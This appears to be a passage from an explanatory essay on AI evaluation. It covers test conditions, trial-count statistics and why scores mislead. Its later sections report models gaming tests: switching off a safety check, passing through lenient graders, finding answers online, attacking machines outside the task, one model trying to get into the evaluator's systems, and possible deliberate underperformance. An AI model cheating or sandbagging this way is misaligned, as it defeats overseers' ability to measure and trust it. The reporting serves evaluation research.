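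Irregular also measured evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, and found almost no improvement from Sol (51%) to GPT-6 Astra (52%). Zero Energy hardly tested this skill because nobody was watching. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's findings, but the two evaluators used different targets and may have different standards for calling one hardened. I would put more weight on the evasion scores when judging what would happen on a monitored network, where avoiding detection matters.

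### Adding a defender to the same network

To measure how much a defender hinders an attacker, researchers need to run attacks on the same network with and without a defender. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with AI agents on both sides. The defending agent could tighten security, look for intruders and respond during the attack.

Without a defender, the attacking agent did well on most of the networks, but on one set of eight it captured only 67 of 164 targets within the hour allowed for each. It captured every target on two networks in that set, one with six machines and one with 30. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added a defender to these two networks, in the most effective arrangement they had tried, the attacker captured no targets on either.

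Results varied more widely on professional training networks. On a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. On a company network, the defender slowed the attack to a third of its speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

That last result changed when a smaller model replaced the leading model as defender. The smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender, so detection speed alone would have been a misleading measure of the defence. Tests with a defender can therefore vary widely in difficulty, and an evaluator needs to say how good the defender was.

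The defenders had advantages that a human security team might not have. In one arrangement, a single agent had full control over every machine in the network. The agents both hardened the machines and reacted to attacks, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. On the smaller networks, an attacker that needed more than an hour would count as a failure even if it was still making progress. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work for two security companies, one of which supplied the professional networks, so they have a commercial interest in showing that tests need defenders.

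The paper dates from April, and the Astra models are much stronger than the models of that time, so it would be rash to conclude that a defender would stop GPT-6.2 Astra. But the defender would presumably be stronger now too, since an opponent can buy the same upgrade. Background noise, by contrast, stays the same when a supplier improves its speech recognition.

### Doctors' questions and patients' questions

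An AI system can also lose most of its success when people use it, even if they are trying to use it well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers. Some participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

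When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models named one in no more than 34.5% of cases, compared with about 47% for the control group. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using them did so no more than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the first message gave only part of the information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but participants then left it out of their answers about half the time, often because the models had also suggested wrong conditions.

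For claims about the model's medical knowledge, 94.9% is the more relevant number, since the second loss could be the users' fault. A health service that wants to offer the chatbot to patients needs the lower number, because patients will be the ones using it. As well as changing the conditions, the experiment scores a person's answer after talking to a model instead of the model's own answer.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients. Those results did not predict how real people would fare.

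The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the gap may remain. The agent in the τ-bench experiment used GPT-5.2, a much later model, and still scored 14 points lower with people than with the easiest simulated customer.

### Moving the camera

Comparisons are cleaner with robots, because a researcher can change one physical detail and keep everything else the same. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate. Leading systems succeed on nearly all of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the tasks in seven ways: the arrangement of objects, the camera's position, the arm's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the amount of noise in the picture.

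Modest changes to the test conditions reduced success rates from 95% to below 30% in the worst cases. The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of change. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger systems, succeeded about 97% of the time on the original tasks. Its success rate was about 93% with a different background and 89% with different lighting, but only 56% when the camera moved and 32% when the robot arm started in a different posture.

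Rewording the instructions seemed to do little harm, but Fei and colleagues found that the systems tended to ignore the instructions altogether. A robot that always picks up the bowl will still succeed when the request for the bowl is reworded. Harding and Sharadin's check for "trying" would catch this. A small drop in harder conditions is therefore evidence of robustness only if the system was using whatever was changed.

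Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on a large, varied set of examples. Its success rate with a moved camera rose to about 93%, close to its rate on the original tasks. Its success rate with a different starting posture stayed at around 30%, so more varied training can evidently remove one weakness without fixing another.

### Noisy phone calls

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) adapted τ-bench-style customer-service tasks for agents that talk on the phone. Using simulated callers, they ran 278 tasks with clear audio and again with background noise, varied accents and more natural interruptions.

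The voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks in clear audio and 26% to 38% in realistic audio. A text-based agent using GPT-5 completed 85%. Switching from text to speech thus appears to reduce task completion far more than adding noise does, although the text and voice agents also used different models.

The gap between the best and worst scores was 20 points in clear audio and 12 in realistic audio. So the agent that did best in clear audio led the weakest by at most 12 points in realistic audio. A company that chose between voice agents by their clear-audio scores would probably overestimate the benefit of paying for the better one. The callers were simulated, so even the lower scores in realistic audio may overstate how well the agents would do with real customers.

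### How long does a low score last?

These gaps can narrow over time. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

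The low score was a reasonable description of the agents of 2025, but it would have been a very poor forecast of what AI could do a year later. Someone planning a career or writing a safety rule in October 2025 needed to know how fast the score was likely to rise, which a single set of results could not show.

Progress was also uneven. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on freelance work, half of Fable 5.2's score. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it finished, so its ability to do freelance work can't be inferred from its ability to break into a hardened network, or vice versa.

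### Which kinds of adversity cost most?

Dividing success in the harder conditions by success in the easier ones gives a rough comparison of the losses. The table leaves out the move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy because the models also changed.

| What changed | Easier | Harder | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI defender added, six and 30 machines | 100% | 0% | None |
| Robot arm started in a new posture | 97% | 32% | 33% |
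| Public used the chatbot, naming a condition | 94.9% | At most 34.5% | At most 36% |
| Robot's camera moved | 97% | 56% | 58% |
| Noise and accents, best voice scores | 51% | 38% | 75% |
| Public used the chatbot, choosing what to do | 56.3% | At most 44.2% | At most 79% |
| People replaced the easiest simulated customer | 77.8% | 63.6% | 82% |
| Robot's background changed | 97% | 93% | 96% |

Opponents that react reduced performance the most, but those figures come from the best defence the researchers tried. On the same study's company network, the attacker kept 55% of its success against one defender and all of it against another. Researchers also choose how far to move a camera and how loud to make street noise, so different choices could reorder much of the table.

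The broad type of adversity is a poor predictor of how much performance falls. A new background and a new camera position both change what the robot sees, but the new background barely reduced its success rate, while the new camera position cut it by nearly half. The system probably didn't rely on the background to find the bowl, whereas the camera's position affected every movement the robot made. For the same group of patients and chatbots, performance also fell far more on naming the illness than on deciding what to do about it, partly because the models had been much better at naming illnesses to begin with.

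## How many trials does each kind of claim need?

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI system that imitates customers' voices can get past the security check on its phone line. It also plans to let another AI system carry out payments that customers request by phone. How many trials the bank needs depends on whether it wants to claim that a system can succeed, that the system succeeds at a certain rate, or that people can rely on it.

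| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The impostor sometimes gets through | A few verified successes, however many failures |
| The impostor gets through less than once in 100 calls | About 300 calls without a success |
| The clerk gets less than one payment in 1,000 wrong | About 3,000 payments without a mistake |

One genuine success proves that the impostor can get through, even if every later attempt fails. The bank should still want a few successes, because a single one could be a scoring error. For example, an employee may have recognised the tester's number and skipped the check.

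### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the impostor gets through on any one call. If the calls are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* would make a long run of failures very unlikely, and statisticians usually reject any value that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

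Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after 300 calls without a success, the bank can be 95% confident that the impostor gets through at most about once in 100 calls. The rule also applies to mistakes, so 3,000 correct payments in a row put the clerk's error rate at no more than about one in 1,000, with the same confidence. The exact minimums for these limits are 299 calls and 2,995 payments. The approximation is rougher for short runs. After ten failed calls, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

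Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published reports of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the reports included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the report.

The limit is the worst rate reasonably compatible with the results, so it is a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 statistics paper, argues that such cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later calculations. If the bank expects 100,000 fraudulent calls a year and multiplies by the 1% limit, it will budget for 1,000 break-ins. Two standard ways of estimating the rate without prior opinion would give about 330 and 170 break-ins. The paper recommends using whatever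 else is known, which here might include how often similar impostors have fooled other banks.

The clerk may fail the test even if the claim about it is true. If it gets one payment in 2,000 wrong, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a mistake. The bank could plan a test that allows one mistake, but that would take about 4,700 payments. Long tests can also be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy cost a median of $168 each, so 300 such runs would cost about $50,000 and 3,000 about $500,000.

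### Declaring a dangerous capability absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this kind of reasoning to AI safety tests in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They say that evaluators readily show that a model can do something dangerous but rarely give rigorous evidence that it can't. In their framework, a capability counts as absent if the success rate is below a threshold set for the test. A model may therefore still succeed on rare occasions when a capability is "absent", and someone has to decide how low the threshold should be.

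Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the trials are independent. They reanalysed published results and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Evaluators can save some trials by checking the results as they go. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It keeps a running score of how well the results fit a safe rate compared with a dangerous one. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula for the score after *n* trials with *S* successes:

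*L* = *S* × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *S*) × ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

Suppose the dangerous rate *p*₀ is 1% and the safe rate *p*₁ is 0.1%. Each failed call adds about 0.009 to the score, and each success subtracts 2.3, which cancels about 254 failures. If the bank accepts a 5% risk of either kind of error, it stops when the score reaches about 2.9 or −2.9. It would declare the impostor safe after 326 failures in a row, or dangerous after two successes in the first 180 or so calls. A test with a fixed number of calls and the same error limits needs 628. If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test averages about 400 calls, a little over a third fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report reductions of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

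The bank can't get the same benefit by using the rule of three and stopping when the results look good. If it restarts the count after every success, it will eventually see 300 failures in a row even from an impostor that gets through 1% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) notes that special intervals must replace ordinary ones when the results determine when a test stops.

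Testing for several capabilities also raises the number of trials needed for each one. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the 1% threshold, ten separate tests with a 5% error rate have about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction, one of those Bukkapatnam and Karuturi discuss, divides the 5% by ten, so each capability needs 528 failures without a success to be cleared, instead of 299.

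For very rare harms, even a huge test may be too small. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to test for a harm rate of 1%. But ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million harmless results. Kaur, who works for a security company, thinks developers should look for other kinds of evidence in such cases instead of building larger benchmarks.

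She also points out that the rate depends on the test procedure as well as the model. Three hundred failed calls with a clumsy script limit the rate only for that script, and a better script might work on the first call.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Most expensive tests have far fewer than 300 trials. In April, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

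The result therefore supports the claims that the model can complete the attack and that its success rate is above 5%. It also makes a rate above two-thirds unlikely. But it doesn't show whether the model usually succeeds, because 50% is well inside the interval. AISI would need about 320 attempts to estimate a rate of 30% to within five percentage points.

The newer checkpoint's six successes in ten give an interval of 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are more informative, since the exact version of the rule of three puts its success rate at 78% or higher. That is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds there, but it could still fail in as many as 22% of runs.

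### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers often combine *k* repeated attempts into a score for succeeding at least once (pass@*k*) or every time (pass^*k*). If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, these scores are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*, as with the reworded questions earlier. An impostor with a 20% chance of getting through on each call has an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten calls. A clerk with a 90% chance of handling each payment correctly has only a 43% chance of getting all of eight payments right.

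The at-least-once score is appropriate for an attacker who can retry freely, or for a programmer who can test ten versions of some code and keep the one that works. These conditions are favourable for the system, even though an attacker's success harms the target. The score is too optimistic if the budget covers only one attempt or nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

The every-time score suits work in which each mistake does damage and nobody will catch it, and defences against a persistent opponent. If the bank's security check stops 90% of the impostor's calls, its every-time score over eight calls is only 43%, so the impostor gets through at least once 57% of the time. But neither score measures performance under noise, unfamiliar requests or a changing opponent unless the attempts include them.

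*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives formulas for estimating both scores from a limited number of attempts by counting groups of attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of Mythos Preview's ten April attempts. Of these groups, 85 contain at least one success and one contains only successes, so the estimates for three attempts are 71% for at least one success and 0.8% for three successes. These estimates are no more certain than the original ten results. A success rate between 7% and 65% would put the at-least-once score between about 19% and 96%.

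If all the attempts fail, the at-least-once estimate and its calculated error are both zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true chance may still be above zero. After ten failures, it is much safer to report an upper limit of 26% than zero.

### When attempts are not independent

Averages can hide big differences between tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave AI agents 507 tasks in simulated business systems, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of single attempts, and its estimated chance of passing all 20 attempts at a task averaged 46.9%. If it had had the same 58.3% chance per attempt on every task, its chance of passing all 20 would have been about one in 50,000, so it must have been very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Kimi-K3 passed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated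 chance of passing every time averaged only 17.6%, so its successes were spread much more widely across tasks.

Repeating a task sometimes adds almost no information about an agent's success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gave agents three attempts per task. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's at-least-once and every-time scores were equal, which means it either passed a task on all three attempts or failed it on all three. A single attempt at each of those tasks would have given the same success rate.

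If the bank tests its clerk on 30 kinds of payment, 100 times each, it will have 3,000 results. But if the clerk handles any given kind either always correctly or always wrongly, those results amount to only 30 trials. By the rule of three, 30 successes would still allow an error rate of about 10% across the wider range of payments from which the bank chose those kinds.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error margins because the evaluators could have picked different questions. NIST's *New Report* describes two question sets, one about tables and the other about logical arguments, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models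 were more consistent when repeating a table question than a logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. For the tables, adding new questions would therefore be more useful than repeating existing ones.

Attempts can also affect each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats its formulas as valid when earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. Testers usually reset everything between attempts, which real opponents don't do. A real bank might lock an account after three failed calls, which would make the at-least-once score too high. An impostor that remembers which security questions it got wrong might do better on the next call, which would make the score too low.

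### Certifying a whole family of tasks

In another ICML paper, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a much larger family of tasks. They assume that the evaluator knows the whole family in advance and can question a fixed model but can't look inside it. The answer depends on whether the claim is about averages or about a rule with no exceptions.

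Suppose the bank wants to know the clerk's average success rate at each of its 20 branches. Estimating one rate to within five percentage points can take nearly 400 tests, so 20 branches with nothing in common would need about 8,000. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general, even if the bank only wants the rate at its worst branch.

The bank needs far fewer tests if its branches receive the same kinds of request in different proportions, because it can run one mixed set of tests and reweight the results for each branch, as the travel insurer did for blurred receipts. The number of tests then depends mainly on how well a single mix can cover all the branches, and it rises only slowly as the bank adds more branches. If one branch often receives a kind of request that is very rare in the mix, the bank needs many more tests to see enough examples of it.

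A claim such as "the model adds correctly every time" is much harder to support by testing. Wu and colleagues imagine a program that gives wrong answers only on one block of consecutive inputs. This takes only a few extra instructions, so even a small program could have this flaw. If there were about 1.1 trillion possible inputs and the block contained a million of them, an evaluator who ran 275,000 tests would miss the whole block at least three-quarters of the time.

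This is consistent with the rule of three. If the evaluator picked those 275,000 inputs at random and found no errors, the error rate is probably below one in 90,000. That bound holds in this example, where the actual rate is about one in a million. But the program still doesn't add perfectly, and an opponent who knows where the block is can make it fail on every attempt.

Wu and colleagues prove their negative result for simple logical circuits and expect something similar for neural networks. The result applies only when the evaluator knows little about how the errors could be arranged. Their example is a program that reports whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. If the evaluator knows that the program has this form but might be checking the wrong positions, any such mistake makes it wrong on exactly half of all inputs. A program with this mistake would have less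 than a one in 1,000 chance of answering correctly on ten random inputs. For claims about rules, knowledge of the system can therefore help more than a very large number of tests.

### More trials in the same conditions

Suppose the bank tests its clerk only with clear recordings of cooperative customers, and the clerk gets 95% of the payments right. More tests make the estimate for those customers extremely precise:

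| Tests with clear recordings | Error margin for clear recordings | Possible success rate on noisy calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 points either way | 0% to 100% |
| 10,000 | About 0.4 points | 0% to 100% |
| 1,000,000 | About 0.04 points | 0% to 100% |

The last column never changes because the error margin measures only the chance variation in which clear recordings the bank picked. Kaur therefore treats having enough tests and having tests that represent real use as separate requirements. The ordering assumption would reduce the upper limit for noisy calls to about 95% but wouldn't provide a lower limit.

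The bank learns far more from a few tests in the harder conditions than from the same number of extra tests on clear recordings. If it can run 1,000 tests and uses 100 of them on one kind of noisy call, its margin of error for clear recordings grows only from about 1.35 points to 1.42, and it learns the success rate on that kind of call to within about ten points.

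## Why do capable systems fail tests and incapable ones pass?

The bank's calculations assume that each pass comes from the ability the bank is testing and each fail from a lack of it. If the results have other causes, running more trials makes the figure more precise but still misleading.

### From 5% to 71%

No language model did very well on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta released in 2024. One group of tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program takes in more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on these. It had to read a whole program and reply with a single input that would exploit the flaw, without writing out any reasoning or trying the input first.

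Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, thought Meta's test was unrealistically difficult, because people find security flaws by repeatedly guessing and checking. Their system, Project Naptime, let a model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten. Extra attempts alone would not have achieved this, since it scored only 20% with 20 attempts using Meta's prompt.

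Better tools did little for weaker models. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% without Naptime and 21% with it. These low scores may not mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked the ability, because Meta's prompt never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 26% to 72%. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too.

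Glazunov and Brand also warned against reading too much into the 100% score. Each test program contained a flaw and an obvious way to reach it, whereas much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look. The 100% was therefore achieved in favourable conditions, even though the 5% score had understated ability on the test.

### Asking about grammar

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always means the ability is missing. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can lower performance without being part of the ability: extra demands in the task, limits on how much computation a model can do before it answers, and interference between processes inside the network.

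In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked language models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to say yes, and Dentella and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question makes an extra demand, because the model must also know what "grammatically correct" means. People can speak a language well without being able to explain its rules.

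Researchers can test a language model's grammar without asking it a question, because the model assigns a probability to any sentence. They can compare the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". On pairs like this, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability all or nearly all of the time. The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside each other, which people judged correctly only 47.1% of the time.

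Hu and colleagues also gave four models the same prompt that people had seen, which asked for one of two letters. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people, while the two older models scored near chance. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already found that asking models about language usually gives worse results than measuring probabilities. They concluded that failing such questions isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

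The linguist Roni Katzir, cited by Hu and Levy, rejects this kind of excuse for language models. He argues that more time can help a person recover from a slip but doesn't help a model, so the model's errors reflect its competence. This argument was more reasonable in 2023, before models routinely reasoned at length.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as extra only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. But a publisher that wants software to mark mistakes in manuscripts needs it to make explicit judgements about grammar, just as the taxi firm needed addresses taken down in traffic.

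### The scrambled alphabet

Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved many letter puzzles as well as students did. One such puzzle asks what *i j k l* becomes if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and most people answer *i j k m*. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), suspected that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data. They made up an alphabet that began *x y l k w*, included it in the prompt and set similar puzzles, on which GPT-3 did worse.

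Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a scrambled alphabet also requires the solver to work out each letter's position in a list, and that language models were bad at counting. In their tests, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code used code to find the positions and did about as well as people.

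Webb and colleagues' comparison changed more than the ability to count, however. They told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) found that GPT models could usually name the letters before and after a given one in a scrambled alphabet, yet did much worse on analogy puzzles that used it. Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits with a blank to fill in, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the blank, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions of a sample grid, so it had apparently understood the layout. Perhaps a model that writes from left to right finds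 it easier to continue a pattern than to fill a gap, which would be another extra demand. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts, so their results don't show how the models would have done with time to reason.

Poor counting is now a much less plausible explanation for failure. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters. They were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with extensive reasoning. If a current model fails a scrambled-alphabet puzzle despite having plenty of time to reason, poor counting is unlikely to be the cause.

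### Too little computing

The letter-counting result is an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call a test-time computational bottleneck. They also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of processing the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", with no change to the network or the prompt.

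Current models can score much higher when given a larger budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and let them submit answers repeatedly. This substantially raised scores in hacking, advanced mathematics and several other areas. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones, solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods, so a specialist might get even higher scores from the same models.

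AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives some of the sizes:

| Test | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | 1 million tokens | 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time | 2.5 million | 50 million | Length up from about 2 expert hours to 14 |
| The Last Ones | Under 30 million | 30 million or more | First complete attacks |

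Extra tokens didn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

AISI also found that tasks that take people longer need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Success then seems to fall more steeply with task length than it would without the limit, which distorts the curves that evaluators use to predict performance on harder tasks. The limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI's estimate of the past year's growth in hacking time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

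A large token budget can be inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, systems solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average. A failure at 10 million tokens would therefore be weak evidence that an attacker with modest funds would also fail.

Tools and prompts matter as well as tokens. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some agent tasks, elicitation affected performance much more than the version of the model did. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ShellBench differed by ten points between two agent programs, which suggests that the choice of program still matters.

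### Faults inside the model and faults in the task

Millière and Rathkopf's remaining factor, mechanistic interference, is harder to spot from outside. Researchers trained small networks to do a kind of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks first memorised examples and later developed a general method. For a while the memorised answers interfered with it, so a network could contain the right method and still do badly on new sums. Harder conditions might strengthen or weaken this kind of interference, and a test score alone wouldn't reveal it.

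Sometimes the task is at fault. Dentella and colleagues counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of their human participants accepted it. A model that agreed with those people lost a mark, perhaps unfairly. AISI once set up a hacking task so badly that nobody could solve it by permitted means. However capable a system is, it could pass a task like that only by cheating.

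Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model may also deliberately do worse in a test than it can. It may then do much better in real use, even in harder conditions.

### Passing without the ability

CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, distinguishes between answers a model picked up in training and answers it finds during a test. In late 2025 it described searching its old test records for the second kind. One of its tests, Cybench, uses 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. Solvers prove success by submitting a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 found solutions on the internet in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. CAISI had also accidentally left a flag in a file that agents could open.

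Other systems pass by exploiting a quirk of the test. In a second group of hacking tests, the models Glazunov and Brand tested had to crash a program through a memory error. Some of the programs also crashed whenever they read a character that wasn't a letter or number, which is far easier to trigger. When Glazunov and Brand removed this quirk, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 76% to 55%.

The order of the answers can also affect a model's score. Lewis and Mitchell found that when GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was more like a third, it was right 89% of the time if the correct story came first but only 61% if it came second. A test that always put the correct story first would not have revealed this gap. They found no comparably strong effect in people.

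Some passes are due to luck. GPT-4 Turbo's 20% score with Meta's original prompt consisted entirely of half-marks, which a model could earn by sending an input whose length happened to fall within a four-byte range. Models that varied their answers more were more likely to hit that range. In Cybench, however, models often guessed at the flags and never guessed correctly. Luck is a serious worry only when a test has few possible answers or gives marks for near misses.

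Choosing which attempts to show has a similar effect. Suppose a robot folds a shirt properly once in 20 attempts on average. A company that films 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one good video. The video is proof that the robot can fold a shirt, but a customer who sees only the video may think it usually succeeds.

Lenient grading can let a system pass without doing the intended task. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server unresponsive. Instead it overwhelmed the server with random data, and the grading program recorded a pass because it checked only whether the server was responding. In a test of repairing real software, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic checks without properly fixing the problem. In one case, a program contained a safety check that failed under certain conditions,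 and o4-mini switched the check off.

### Prohibited shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) analyses how often models cheat in AISI's hacking tests. It defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't allow. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. AISI had not asked any of the models to cheat.

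All five models tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI used another language model to look for cheating and treats these figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't part of the task and probing the test software for the answer. On the task that AISI had set up wrongly, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

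These rates measure attempted cheating, not false positives. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has raised its reported results. But it says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cheating can also reveal an ability that the test wasn't measuring. A model that breaks into the test software instead of solving the puzzle has still shown some hacking ability. An evaluator who only deletes the pass would lose that useful evidence.

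### Which causes carry over?

Whether a misleading result also misleads about harder conditions depends on whether its cause is still present there.

| Cause | Persists when | Vanishes when |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Users have no better tools or prompts | An expert builds better ones |
| Unrelated demand | The job includes the same demand | The job doesn't include it |
| Small budget | Users can't pay for more | Somebody can |
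| Broken task | Real work has the same fault | Real work doesn't |
| Memorised answer | The same questions come up again | The questions are new |
| Answer found online | Somebody has published a solution | The problem is new or the system is offline |
| Quirk of the test | Real cases share the quirk | They don't |
| Lucky guess | Retries are free and success is obvious | Only one attempt counts |
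| Selected demonstration | Users can pick the best attempt | Every attempt counts |
| Lenient grading | Users need only what the grader checked | They need the full result |
| Cheating | The forbidden route is still open | Somebody has closed it |

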